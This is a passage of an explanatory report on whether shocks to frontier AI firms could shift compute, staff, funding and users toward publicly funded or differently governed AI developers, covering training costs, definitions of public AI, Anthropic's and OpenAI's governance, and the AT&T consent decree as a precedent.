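# Public and Differently Governed AI Development After Shocks to the Leading Firms

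## How leading AI models are built, and who builds them

The most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems are large language models. These programs take in text, and often images or sound, and produce text, computer code or commands to other software. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are the best-known products. A frontier firm is a company, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, that trains models at or near the highest capability of the day. Public bodies and universities also train language models, but on far smaller budgets.

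### Training, weights and access

A language model is a neural network, in effect a very long calculation containing billions of adjustable numbers called parameters, or weights. The weights start out random, and training changes them a little at a time until the calculation gives useful results. The finished weights are large but ordinary computer files, and anyone with a copy and enough chips can run the model.

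The first stage is pretraining, in which developers collect a huge body of text and split it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The network assigns a probability to each possible next token. The training program compares this prediction with the token that actually follows, then adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that would have improved the prediction. Leading models train on tens of trillions of tokens, in runs that can last more than 100 days, according to the *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (HAI). The result is a base model, which can continue almost any text plausibly but does not reliably follow instructions or refuse harmful requests.

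Post-training turns the base model into something people can use. Developers train it on examples of good answers (supervised fine-tuning). They also give it many tasks, score its attempts, and adjust the weights so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely (reinforcement learning). A group that cannot afford pretraining can post-train weights that another developer has released, at a small fraction of the cost.

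Running a trained model to answer users is called inference, and every use costs money. Stanford HAI notes that within months, answering queries with a popular model can use more energy than training it did. OpenAI serves around a billion people. Epoch AI, a nonprofit institute that tracks the inputs to AI development, estimates in *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) that OpenAI used about half of its computing power in 2025 for inference and the rest for research and training.

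Developers also differ in how much they release. With a closed model, the weights stay on servers that the developer controls, and users send requests over the internet. The developer can change the model or cut a user off. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, and no one can recall the copies afterwards, though the training data and code may remain secret. A fully open model comes with its weights, training code and training data, or enough of them for others to repeat the training. Full openness is rare. Of the 95 notable models of 2025 that Stanford HAI sorted by access, developers withheld the training code for 80 and published it as open source for only four. The most common form of release was access through an API, which lets other software send requests to the developer's servers. It was used for 45 of the 95 models.

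Open-weight models are slightly weaker than the best closed ones. On tests of cyber skills, the leading open-weight model in October 2026, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored level with the best closed models of six to seven months earlier, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*.

### How much computation a model takes

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). For language models a simple rule gives a good approximation:

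training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The six is the approximate number of operations that training requires per parameter for each token. The network uses each parameter in one multiplication and one addition to make a prediction, and working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more operations per parameter. Some large models activate only part of their network for each token, so the rule counts only their active parameters.

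A well-equipped public project could train a model with 9 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens. The rule gives 6 × (9 × 10^9) × (10^13) = 5.4 × 10^23 FLOP. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, convert compute into cost by dividing it by the operations a chip performs in an hour and multiplying by the hourly rent. The operations per hour are the chip's peak speed times its utilisation, the share of that speed achieved in practice. Nvidia's H100, the standard chip for comparisons, has a peak of about 10^15 operations a second. At a quarter of that speed, the model needs roughly 600,000 GPU-hours (a GPU-hour is one AI chip running for one hour), which would cost about $1.2 million at $2 an hour. Under the ranges that Denain and Wu assume for utilisation and rent, the cost could be anywhere from $0.7 million to $3 million.

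No frontier firm has published a comparable figure for 2026, so the best estimates are outsiders' inferences from the supply of chips. In *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, a post on the forum LessWrong, Vladimir Nesov estimates about 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP for a leading 2026 model, "probably Mythos 5", which is Anthropic's. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, quoted in *Over eight months of progress in two*, guessed around 10^27 for Mythos from Anthropic's total computing power. The two figures are close, but they rest on the same kind of reasoning, so neither does much to confirm the other. They are consistent with Epoch AI's estimate of about 5 × 10^26 for Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in 2025. On Nesov's estimate, the frontier model took about 2,400 times as much computation as the 9-billion-parameter one.

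### Why each generation cost more

Firms did not arrive at such numbers by accident. In 2020 researchers at OpenAI published scaling laws for language models, formulas fitted to experiments that relate a model's prediction error to its size, its data and its training compute. A DeepMind team revised them in 2022, in work that produced a model named Chinchilla. The DeepMind formula is

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

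where L is the average error in predicting the next token, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the error that would remain however large the model, because text is never fully predictable. A and B are constants. The other two terms shrink as the model and its data grow, and the exponents α and β, about 0.34 and 0.28 in the original fit, set how fast. Ten times the parameters cuts the first of these terms by a little over half; ten times the data cuts the other by a little under half. Doing both takes a hundred times the compute. A hundredfold increase therefore removes about half of the error that training can remove at all.

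Those terms are steep but predictable. A firm could train a series of small models, fit the curve, and forecast the error of a much larger model before paying for it. Lower prediction error had also tended to bring better performance on practical tasks, although the formula can't be used to forecast any particular ability. Investors could therefore estimate roughly what more money would buy, which is unusual in research, and so could every competitor. The scale-driven path means improving models mainly by using more computing power, data and money in each generation. How much of the progress came from scale is disputed.

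Training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, or roughly 10,000-fold in total, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*. Training costs have risen more slowly, by 3.5 times a year, partly because newer chips provide more computation per dollar. However, the final training run of GPT-5, OpenAI's 2025 flagship, used less compute than that of its predecessor, GPT-4.5, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't*. Developing GPT-5 still probably took more compute in total, once experiments are included.

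The cost of a frontier run is uncertain. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* charts Epoch AI's estimates up to July 2026 and finds that the cost of the most expensive run has risen from under a million dollars a decade ago to hundreds of millions today, about ten times the cost of GPT-4 in 2023. These figures spread the purchase price of the chips over their working life and omit models without an estimate. At the H100 rents used above, Nesov's 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP would cost nearly $3 billion. Newer chips and lower-precision arithmetic reduce that cost, so a sensible range for the largest runs of 2026 is several hundred million dollars to somewhat over a billion.

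The final training run is the smaller part of the expense. Denain and Wu estimate that of the roughly $5 billion OpenAI spent on computing for research and development in 2024, only about $500 million went to the final training of released models. The rest paid for experiments, generating training data, and unreleased models. Firms test their methods at small scale because a mistake in a long run is so costly. Sholto Douglas of Anthropic, quoted in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, said he wanted to be sure of the algorithm before placing the large bet. Denain and Wu found a similar pattern at two much smaller Chinese companies, where final runs took 12% of research computing at Z.ai and 23% at MiniMax. A developer that follows the leaders should in principle be able to skip many of their experiments. MiniMax's higher share fits that idea, but Z.ai's, which is close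 to OpenAI's, does not. A public project that budgets only for its final run is therefore likely to be underfunded.

The stock of chips used for this work is very large and includes many kinds. Epoch AI estimates its size in H100-equivalents, the number of H100 chips that would supply the same computing power.

| Developer | Computing power in use, December 2025 (million H100-equivalents) | 90% range |
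|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 |

These Epoch AI estimates cover research, training and inference together. They are already old for this industry. OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on computing in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget, and by November 2026 a single SpaceXAI data centre in Memphis held the equivalent of 1.5 million H100s.

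OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of their AI chips from companies such as Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Oracle. Those four and Meta, all American companies, own over 70% of the world's AI computing power, and Google alone owns about a quarter, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the world total at the end of 2025, and that the five leading developers together probably used under half. If OpenAI or Anthropic failed, the companies that own the chips it rents would still have them and would decide who rented them next.

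### Who builds the leading models

Companies build almost all leading AI models. Stanford HAI counted 95 notable models from 2025 by sector, and 87 of them (91.6%) came from industry. Five came from collaborations between companies and universities, one from academia, and two from other kinds of organisation. OpenAI led with 19, followed by Google with 12 and the Chinese company Alibaba with 11. The United States produced 50, China 30, and South Korea, in third place, five.

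The word "notable" needs some care here. Stanford takes its list from Epoch AI, whose staff select the models by hand, and the list is no census. Under the rules that Epoch AI publishes, a model qualifies if it meets any one of several tests:

- more than 5,000 citations;
- more than a million monthly users;
- the best performance of its time on a recognised task;
- historical significance;
- a high training cost, meaning over $1 million or 1% of the cost of the most expensive model to date, whichever is greater.

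Staff may also add a model they judge equally important. The cost and user tests favour rich developers. Universities do well on citations, but these take years to build up, so they help few models in the year of their release. The 9-billion-parameter model in the example above would probably fail the cost test, since 1% of the cost of the most expensive run is now several million dollars. The figure of over 90% is therefore a fair guide to who makes the large and widely used models, but not to who does good research.

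Universities once did much better on the same count. In 2012 three researchers at the University of Toronto used two graphics cards to train AlexNet, the image-recognition network that set off the current wave of AI. Stanford HAI estimates that training it emitted 0.01 tons of carbon, compared with nearly 73,000 tons for Grok 4. As the price of training a competitive model rose from thousands of dollars to millions and then hundreds of millions, research grants could no longer cover it, and academic groups lost the means to test their ideas at full scale. Companies with cloud businesses or large investors could keep paying. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025) found that industry's share of notable models rose from 60% in 2023 to nearly 90% in 2024, though academia still led in highly cited research.

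If the leading AI firms suffered a shock, such as a conflict with a government, a cut-off of access or a financial collapse, could it move a lasting share of computing power, skilled staff, funding or users to public bodies, universities or organisations governed in other ways? If so, would those developers build AI differently, or would they also rely on scale, but with less money?

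## What makes a model public or differently governed

People call an AI model public for different reasons. A government may have paid for it, a public institution may own it, or anyone may be free to download it. A model can fit one of these descriptions and not the others, so it helps to separate five questions:

- Who pays to train the model, and later to run it?
- Who owns the weights, and the chips that produced them?
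- Who decides what to build and release, and who appoints those people?
- Who may use the model, and at what price?
- Who may inspect it, including its training data and code as well as its answers?

Public money paid for much of BLOOM, a language model released in 2022, but no public body ran it. The French government subsidised the computing time on a public supercomputer. Hugging Face, the company that runs the main website for sharing models, coordinated more than 1,000 contributors from 250 organisations. People outside the project could download the model.

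People may be allowed to use a model without having any influence over how it is developed. Linåker, Osborne and colleagues (2025), in *A Cartography of Open Collaboration in Open Source AI*, interviewed 17 developers from 14 open projects and found arrangements ranging from central control by a company to loosely organised volunteer groups. They also note that most developers of open language models finish a model before releasing it, with little outside collaboration until then. By the time of release, the developer has already chosen the languages, the training data and most of the safety measures.

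People also disagree about what makes a model open to inspection. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open source software, applies the term "open source AI" only to systems whose developers release the weights, the code, and either the training data or sufficiently detailed information about it. Many models marketed as open source are only open-weight and don't meet this definition.

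### Two definitions of public AI

The Public AI Network (2024), a coalition of researchers and technologists, sets three tests, and a project has to pass all of them.

Public access means that everyone can use essential capabilities free or at cost. Publishing the code is not enough if people lack the equipment, money or language to use it. Public accountability means that the public has ultimate control, so developers must change direction when the public objects. The Network does not prescribe a mechanism, which could be a regulator, a public institution that does the development itself, or a citizens' assembly with formal powers. The last test, permanent public goods, requires funding and a legal structure that keep the model available and prevent a private owner from closing it off. Public ownership is the traditional way to do this, but the Network also accepts philanthropic money and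 partnerships with companies if the terms rule out private capture.

*Public AI* (Sieker, Tarkowski and colleagues, 2025) treats publicness as a matter of degree, with a six-level "gradient of publicness" based on three characteristics. Public attributes are openness, accessibility and the ability to work with other systems. Public functions are contributions to public goals, such as civic participation or research, beyond adding one more supplier to a market. Public control can be public oversight, public funding or production by a public body. The Bertelsmann Stiftung, a German foundation, commissioned the white paper with support from Open Future, a think tank.

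| Level | Example | Public attributes | Public functions | Public control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Company-made components, openly shared | PyTorch, software for training models | High | Low to moderate | Low to moderate |
| 2. Company-run infrastructure with a public purpose | Hugging Face | High | Moderate | Low |
| 3. Public computing infrastructure | The EU's AI Factories | Unclear | Low to moderate | Moderate to high |
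| 4. Publicly provided components | Common Voice, a collection of recorded speech | High | Moderate to high | High |
| 5. Complete system built on commercial computers | OLMo, a fully open American model | High | Moderate to high | Low, at least over computing |
| 6. Complete public system | Alia, a Spanish model | High | Moderate to high | Moderate to high |

The levels do not form a single scale. Public control drops from high at level 4 to low at level 5 because the order also reflects how much of an AI system each project covers. Some ratings are generous, such as Common Voice's high score for public control even though it belongs to Mozilla, a private nonprofit. Sieker and colleagues also call public control the minimum condition for publicness but allow "weak forms" that lack it. The gradient works better as a checklist. For instance, it shows that OLMo's developer depended on Google's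 computers, while the Barcelona Supercomputing Center trained Alia on its own machines.

The definitions differ most on control. The Public AI Network requires the public to have final control, while Sieker and colleagues say public funding or oversight can be enough. The definitions also differ on access. A model that anyone can download but nobody hosts scores well on public attributes, but it fails the Network's access test for anyone without suitable chips.

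The two proposals also differ in ambition. The Network wants shared computers and data, as well as public utilities that compete directly with the dominant firms. Sieker and colleagues advise against building competitors to commercial systems and prefer to reduce dependence on those systems, though they still want at least one fully open model close to the frontier. A government that followed the Network's proposal would need far more money and would be more likely to end up on the scale-driven path.

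Other proposals differ over the state's role. As Sieker and colleagues report, the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, a policy centre at an American university, wants the government to fund, own and operate computers and models. The Mozilla Foundation fears dependence on governments as well as on companies.

In this report, a public model is one that a public body funds and has a real say over, whether or not its files are released. A differently governed model is one whose developer answers to someone other than ordinary shareholders, such as a foundation, university, consortium or state. Apertus, a Swiss model from public universities, fits both definitions, as does the model planned by OpenEuroLLM, a consortium of European institutions with EU funding.

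A "real say" has to mean more than regulation, or every model sold in a regulated market would count as public. The Public AI Network compares regulation to a brake because it can stop a company from doing something but does not let citizens steer.

### Public AI and its neighbours

Sovereign AI is AI that a country can run without another country's permission, whoever owns it. France could get it from a private French company, or from a Chinese developer whose model weights the French government had downloaded onto its own machines. In either case, French citizens would have no say in how the developer built the model. A model can also be public but not sovereign, as when a public university trains it on rented American computers and could lose access to them. A summary of the *Public AI* white paper, published under the same title on the OECD's AI policy site, argues for moving beyond national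 strategies that measure success by the number of chips a country acquires. Most national projects cannot compete at the frontier, and cooperation would let them pool their resources.

Releasing a model's weights openly determines who may use the model and, in part, who may inspect it. It does not change who pays for the model, owns it or makes decisions about it. Nonprofit control changes who makes those decisions, but the nonprofit's directors may not be accountable to anyone outside the board.

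A state shareholding changes who owns a company but may change nothing else. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Amazon held 14.6% of Anthropic after the company's share sale in November 2026, in a class of shares with no vote on general matters. A government with the same shares would receive part of the profits but have no say over the models. The effect of a public stake in an AI company therefore depends heavily on which rights come with the shares.

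Nationalisation goes further, since the state takes over the whole company or its assets and can replace the management. It does not necessarily widen access, because a government could nationalise a frontier firm and reserve its best model for the armed forces.

### Five hard cases

The cases below show how far the five answers can diverge.

| Model | Who pays | Who owns | Who decides | Who may use | Who may inspect |
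|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's open-weight models | The company | The company | The company | Anyone | Anyone, but not the training data |
| OLMo | Donors, the US government, Nvidia | A nonprofit | The nonprofit | Anyone | Anyone, including data and code |
| A ministry's internal model | Taxpayers | The state | Ministers and officials | Civil servants | Officials and auditors |
| Anthropic's Claude | Investors and customers | Shareholders | A board with a majority elected by a trust | Customers | Anthropic and selected testers |
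| OpenAI's closed models | Investors and customers | Shareholders, including a foundation | A board appointed by the foundation | Customers | OpenAI and selected testers |

DeepSeek is a private Chinese company that publishes the weights of its main models. Sieker and colleagues class such models as limited in publicness. Other developers can build on them, which has some public benefit, but the training data and much of the process remain hidden. DeepSeek's models are neither public nor differently governed, but they matter a great deal to public projects because a university can post-train the weights and avoid paying for pretraining. The university would control its own version but would rely on a foreign company for newer weights.

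OLMo comes from the Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit in Seattle. In 2025 the US National Science Foundation, a government funding agency, announced $75 million for the institute's open models, and Nvidia announced $77 million. Nvidia has a clear interest in funding them, since more people training models means more customers for its chips. The institute still chooses what to train, and outsiders can examine the data and code for signs of a sponsor's influence, so the money does not make OLMo an Nvidia product. But the institute is vulnerable if Nvidia loses interest. OLMo is differently governed, but whether it is also public depends on how much say the government gets in return for its grant. A research grant usually gives the funder influence over one project, but not over who runs the institution.

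The definitions differ most on a model that a ministry trains for its own staff. Such a model fits the Vanderbilt proposal, which argues for public AI partly as a source of secure systems for defence. It fails the Public AI Network's access test because citizens can't use it. It is public under the funding-and-say definition, as a government's internal tax software is, but citizens have a say only through elections, parliament and auditors, and secrecy weakens all three.

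#### Anthropic

Anthropic became a listed company when its share sale closed on 20 November 2026 (Anthropic, 2026), but its new shareholders have almost no control over it. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes the several classes of share set out in the October filing. Together, the shares on public sale can never carry more than 49.9% of the general vote. A single share, held through a company that belongs to the seven co-founders, carries the other 50.1%. If most of the founders can't agree how to use it, its vote follows the split among the ordinary shares. It lapses once that company has had fewer than three founders in it for 90 days.

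The general vote elects three of the seven directors, so the founders' share decides only those seats. The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects the other four, and one of those seats needs an additional approval. The trust holds one share, which has no claim on profits and does not expire.

The trust has not always held its board majority in practice. *Anthropic's corporate structure*, an early October post by the LessWrong forum user loops (2026), described a board on which one of the trust's four seats was vacant. That left three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by shareholders, and the charter then in force gave the chief executive the deciding vote in a tie.

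Anthropic's developers therefore answer to someone other than ordinary shareholders, which makes Claude a differently governed model, but they do not answer to the public. The trustees serve renewable one-year terms and choose their own successors by majority vote, after notifying a committee of the company's board. In October the four sitting trustees included Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve, and Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank. They have public experience, but no voter or elected official appointed them to the trust or can remove them.

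Contracts limit what any board can do. Zinner puts Anthropic's commitments at roughly $900 billion over many years, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, with about $70.7 billion due in the twelve months after September 2026. Even if directors wanted a much less expensive approach to AI, the company would still owe this money. Several suppliers also hold shares without general voting rights. Their contracts give them rights over when Anthropic can draw financing and what happens if it misses a rent payment, though Zinner found no sign that a supplier had used those rights to pressure the company.

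#### OpenAI

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit and added a profit-making arm in 2019 to raise money for computing. Under a reorganisation announced in October 2025, the nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation and the business became a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside profit. The foundation held about 26% of the business at that point, slightly less than Microsoft. The foundation's power comes from a separate right to appoint and remove the company's directors. When the new structure began, almost all of the foundation's directors also sat on the company board they were responsible for supervising.

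OpenAI is subject to limited public oversight under charity law. The attorneys general of Delaware and California, who supervise charities on the public's behalf, negotiated conditions before letting the reorganisation proceed. One condition preserved a foundation committee's power to halt the release of a model on safety grounds. The attorneys general can enforce the foundation's purpose but have no role in choosing what OpenAI builds.

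Staff and a supplier of computing power can make a board's decision unworkable even when the board has the legal right to make it. In November 2023, the board of OpenAI's nonprofit used its legal authority to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, which supplied OpenAI's computing power and had offered them jobs. Altman returned within five days, and most of the directors who had voted to dismiss him left the board.

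OpenAI and Anthropic have unusual governance, but both still pursue AI development through scale. At the end of 2025 they were among the three AI developers using the most computing power. Customers who left OpenAI for Anthropic would be moving between two differently governed developers, but development would stay with the frontier firms. Only organisations outside that group could represent a real alternative.

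### The economic case for public provision

Economists call something a public good if one person's use leaves no less for others and nobody can be kept from using it. Published model weights come close to meeting this definition. Training a model has a high fixed cost, but another copy of the weights costs almost nothing. Private buyers tend to underfund public goods because each would rather wait for someone else to pay.

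Suppose a model for a small language costs $1.2 million to develop. A thousand organisations would each gain $1,500 from it, and another 2,000 would each gain $300. The total benefit is $2.1 million, so the model is worth building, but no single organisation would pay for it alone. A company that charged $300 would collect $900,000 and lose money. At $1,500 it would collect $1.5 million and make a profit, but the other 2,000 organisations would go without the model, even though copying it costs almost nothing. If development cost $1.8 million, no single price would cover it, although the total benefit would still be greater than the cost. A government could pay for the model from taxes and publish the weights for everyone.

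The example favours governments because it assumes that officials can estimate the benefits and that the money has no better use. It also leaves out the possibility that a company might charge different customers different prices. Even so, it explains a gap in the market. AI Sweden, a national AI centre, developed GPT-SW3 because ChatGPT was poor at Swedish and other Scandinavian languages. The argument applies less well to general-purpose models in English, where companies can keep the weights closed, charge for access and attract enormous investment. The market supplies plenty of these models, though it may still supply too few open ones.

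The calculation also leaves out the cost of running the model. Tan, Vincent and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue for public AI but concede that "inference isn't cheap". If F is the cost of training, c the cost of answering one query and q the number of queries, the total cost is

total cost = F + c × q

Everyone can share the benefit of F. The second part grows with every use, and a chip answering one person's question can't answer another's at the same time. Tan and colleagues therefore call frontier models impure public goods. They compare them with a library whose books are free but whose catalogue has grown so large that readers must hire a guide. A public model's running cost would depend on how much people used it, and could rise each year if the model were successful.

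Developers have two main ways to deal with this. They can publish the weights and let others run the model, which leaves the public developer dependent on outside funding while hosting companies profit from its work. The Public AI Network reports that builders of public models already face this problem. The developer also misses out on information, since the records of what users asked and where the model failed stay scattered among the hosts. Alternatively, a public body can run the service and charge a fee that covers its costs, which would still satisfy the Network's access test. The Public AI Inference Utility, a nonprofit, offers free access to Apertus and other public models using donated computing power, but donations are an unreliable basis for a service that schools or hospitals might depend on.

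A further objection is that Meta, Alibaba, DeepSeek and other companies already train strong models at their own expense and release weights that any university can download. A government that trains a weaker model may therefore be paying for something it could have had free. Usage figures give this objection some support. In late January 2026, an 8-billion-parameter model from Meta's Llama family had 6 million monthly downloads on Hugging Face, compared with 170,000 for an OLMo model of similar size.

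Tan and colleagues, several of whom work for organisations that would benefit from public funding, reply that access is different from governance and that companies can withdraw access. They cite reports that Llama 4 would be the last release in its series as Meta moved towards closed models, and Alibaba's removal of free access to its Qwen Code tool in April 2026. They also argue that public resources can produce something people want, citing LAION, a nonprofit that used public supercomputers to train an audio model with 14 million monthly downloads.

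The reply is stronger about future models than about existing ones. Meta can't recall the copies of Llama already on other people's machines, but a model that nobody updates soon falls behind. Public bodies that rely on company releases therefore need some company, perhaps a Chinese one, to keep publishing. They could prepare for the releases to stop by keeping a team and enough computing power to adapt the best open weights available and, if necessary, train their own models. That would cost far less than competing at the frontier, but the team would have to be in place before the releases stopped.

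## How a shock might redirect development, and two earlier cases

A public team with its own computing power would have most to gain if something went badly wrong at a frontier firm. The argument that such a shock could redirect AI development has four premises:

- Damage: the shock does lasting harm, either to the firm or to the people who relied on it.
- Destination: some of what the firm loses goes to public projects or other developers outside the frontier group, and not to rival firms.
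- Capacity: those developers can put it to use.
- Path: they then develop AI differently, instead of following the scale-driven path with less money.

All four conditions must hold for a shock to redirect development. Without lasting damage to the leading firms, no resources become available. If customers and staff go to a rival, the industry has a new leader but the same structure. If public developers can't absorb the resources that reach them, those resources soon move to someone who can. If public developers copy the frontier firms' methods, they build the same kind of AI. Damage, destination and capacity are enough to produce a shift, meaning a lasting move of training compute, skilled staff, funding or users. Path is also needed for that shift to lead to a different kind of AI.

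### Why each premise might fail

Frontier firms can recover quickly, as OpenAI did after its leadership crisis of November 2023. A firm whose share price falls still has its model weights and staff, at least at first. The lasting damage may be to users' confidence. A ministry that loses access to a model for a month may decide never to depend on one foreign supplier again, even if the supplier later does well.

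When a firm does lose business, its customers will most likely go to its rivals. An office that can no longer use Claude can connect its software to ChatGPT or Gemini within days. Staff can also move to other large companies, and the OpenAI employees who threatened to resign in 2023 had job offers from Microsoft. Local loyalty has had little effect so far. *Airbus for AI* (Tan, Jackson and colleagues, 2025) reports that ChatGPT had about 80% of the world's consumer chatbot market in July 2025, while the chatbot of the French company Mistral had under 4% even in France. People made those choices when every product was available, so the figures are a weaker guide to what they would do if the leading product disappeared, though the next most convenient one would probably also come from a frontier firm.

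Public bodies are often too slow to take advantage of an opening. Tan, Jackson and colleagues blame bureaucracy, a shortage of investors willing to take risks, fear of copyright claims, and a lack of people who can turn a research model into a product. Spending $30 million on a model or $500 million on a data centre is a large commitment for a government, but it isn't enough to compete with the leading firms. Countries working separately also duplicate one another's work, and the models they produce go largely unused. Tan, Jackson and colleagues want governments to pool their efforts in a single company, so they have a reason to stress the failures of national laboratories. But OLMo's low download figures compared with Llama's support their criticism.

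New owners may also copy the old method. The company that Tan, Jackson and colleagues propose would build frontier models and compete directly with ChatGPT and Claude. It would start with existing open models, since they don't think a new company needs a $2 billion training run at the outset, but it would still aim for scale. Their inspiration is Airbus, which European governments set up to compete with American aircraft manufacturers. Airbus changed who built large airliners and where, but it built the same kind of product. They also quote Altman saying in 2021 that OpenAI had looked for public funding before it adopted a profit-making structure, and had found no interest. If a government had agreed, the same researchers would probably have trained much the same models at public expense.

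### What each kind of shock would release

Different shocks free up different resources, and public projects are better placed to receive some of them than others.

| Shock | What it frees up | Who would probably benefit first |
|---|---|---|
| Exclusion from contracts | Users and their spending | A rival frontier firm |
| Loss of access | Users in the affected countries, and political will | Rival firms and developers of open-weight models |
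| Financial collapse | Staff and computing power | Richer technology companies |
| Serious accident | Political will | Regulators, and firms with a better safety record |
| Shortage of chips | Nothing directly, though it may create political will | Companies that already own chips |

Exclusion from contracts happens when a large customer, usually a government, refuses to buy from a firm, as the Pentagon did with Anthropic in 2026. The customer can spend its budget elsewhere, but its staff still need a model, which favours suppliers that can deliver immediately. The excluded firm keeps its researchers and computing power and can use them to serve other customers.

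Users may lose access to a firm's models and suffer for it even while the firm stays healthy. The US export order of June 2026 made this a pressing concern in Europe. A government cut-off would help public projects more than an ordinary commercial dispute would, because the same government could also cut off the firm's domestic rivals, so switching from one American supplier to another would offer little protection. Open-weight models that users had already downloaded would keep working, so they would be the easiest replacement.

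A financial collapse would free up the most staff and computing power. Employees whose shares had lost their value would have less reason to stay, and the owners of the chips would need new customers and might lower their prices. A university with cash could hire people and rent machines that it couldn't previously afford. But the investors' money would be gone, and a government facing a wider financial crisis might cut research spending just when that money could buy the most. In *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, Schneier and Sanders propose a more direct route, in which the state would take over the failed firms.

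A serious accident would mainly change what voters and politicians were prepared to support. Their support would help a developer only once a government turned it into a budget, a law or an order for a product. It could also hurt public projects if it led to new safety licences, which a large company can afford more easily than a university can. The outcome would depend largely on what people blamed. If they blamed one firm's carelessness, its customers would move to a competitor with a better reputation. If they blamed the race to build ever larger models, governments might pay for research into other methods.

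A shortage of chips would strengthen the path premise and weaken the capacity premise. Every developer would have a reason to do more with less computation. But public developers would find it hard to expand, and the big cloud companies would decide who got most of the available chips. A public laboratory that already owned a supercomputer would be better placed than one that rented computing time, and might attract researchers who had lost access elsewhere.

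Several shocks could also arrive together. For example, a chip shortage might push an indebted firm into financial collapse, leaving its staff to look for work when nobody could give them enough computing power.

### What would count as a shift

Announcements are a poor guide to whether resources have moved. A government can promise a data centre that it never fills, and a researcher who resigns from OpenAI may join Google a month later. Each of the four resources needs a measure of actual use.

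| Resource | Useful measure | Misleading measure |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | GPU-hours that public developers use for experiments and training | Planned capacity of a data centre |
| Skilled staff | People who leave frontier firms and still work for public developers two years later | Resignations |
| Funding | Money that funders have paid out, including running costs | Multi-year pledges |
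| Users | People and organisations that use a model every month | Downloads |

The two-year threshold is arbitrary, but it is long enough to exclude most temporary appointments and emergency measures. A longer threshold would be safer for judging funding, because a government may pay for one model after a crisis and lose interest before paying for another.

A public developer's computing power matters both in absolute terms and relative to the frontier. If a public developer doubled its computing power over a year in which frontier training compute again grew fivefold, it could do twice as much research, but its computing power relative to the frontier would fall by 60%. Development as a whole would become more concentrated.

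A simple calculation shows how the premises combine. The numbers here are invented. Suppose a frontier firm permanently loses 20% of its business, 5% of the lost business goes to public projects, and those projects can serve half of what reaches them:

share moved = 0.20 × 0.05 × 0.50 = 0.005, or 0.5%

The shock cost the firm 20% of its business, but only 0.5% of its original business has moved to public projects. Doubling their capacity would raise that figure to 1% at most, because no more business than that reaches them. If 25% of the lost business turned to public projects, the formula would give 2.5%, but that assumes they could still serve half of a much larger number of customers. With the same staff and machines as before, they would still serve 0.5% and turn the rest away, so a sudden rise in demand does little for a public project that can't expand.

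A shift of half a per cent could transform public AI without much affecting the leading firms. For a service with a billion users, half a per cent is 5 million people. The same share of OpenAI's computing power at the end of 2025 would be about 8,700 H100-equivalents, enough to supply the 600,000 GPU-hours for a 9-billion-parameter model in about three days.

None of these measures shows that the shock caused the change. Public computing budgets were already growing, and some projects would have hired former OpenAI staff anyway. An evaluator has to estimate what would have happened without the shock, for instance by comparing countries that lost access to a model with similar countries that kept it. Economists have made a similar estimate for a major American antitrust settlement.

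### The AT&T decree and Bell Labs

In the mid-1950s the American Telephone & Telegraph Company (AT&T) controlled 98% of long-distance telephone facilities in the United States and 85% of local ones. It bought its equipment from its own manufacturer, Western Electric. Its research subsidiary, Bell Labs, had invented the transistor and employed around 1% of the country's scientists and engineers. Together these companies formed the Bell System.

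In January 1949 the US government sued to separate Western Electric from AT&T and split Western Electric into three competing companies. The Department of Defense opposed the plan because it relied on Bell Labs for military research. *Unix and Adversarial Interoperability* (2020), an article from the digital rights group Electronic Frontier Foundation, reports that AT&T won a reprieve during the Korean War by pointing to its importance to the military. The defence secretary later wrote that a break-up would be "contrary to the vital interests of our nation", and the attorney general invited AT&T to suggest concessions it could accept. A government that depends on a dominant firm may therefore protect it from a shock, although the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic in 2026 shows that this protection is not guaranteed.

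The two sides settled on 24 January 1956 through a consent decree, a court order whose terms they had agreed. The court heard no testimony and decided no disputed facts, according to a later ruling in the same case (*United States v. Western Elec. Co., Inc*, U.S. District Court for the District of New Jersey, 1981). AT&T kept Western Electric. In return, it had to license its existing patents free of charge to almost anyone who applied, charge only reasonable royalties on later ones, and stay out of every business except telecommunications. The free licences covered 7,820 patents, or 1.3% of all unexpired US patents.

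#### How the decree affected later inventions

*How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation* (Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues, 2017) used patent citations to measure the effect. An inventor who builds on an earlier patent has to cite it, even when the licence is free, so citations give a rough count of later inventions that used Bell's work. The count is imperfect because patent examiners add some of the citations.

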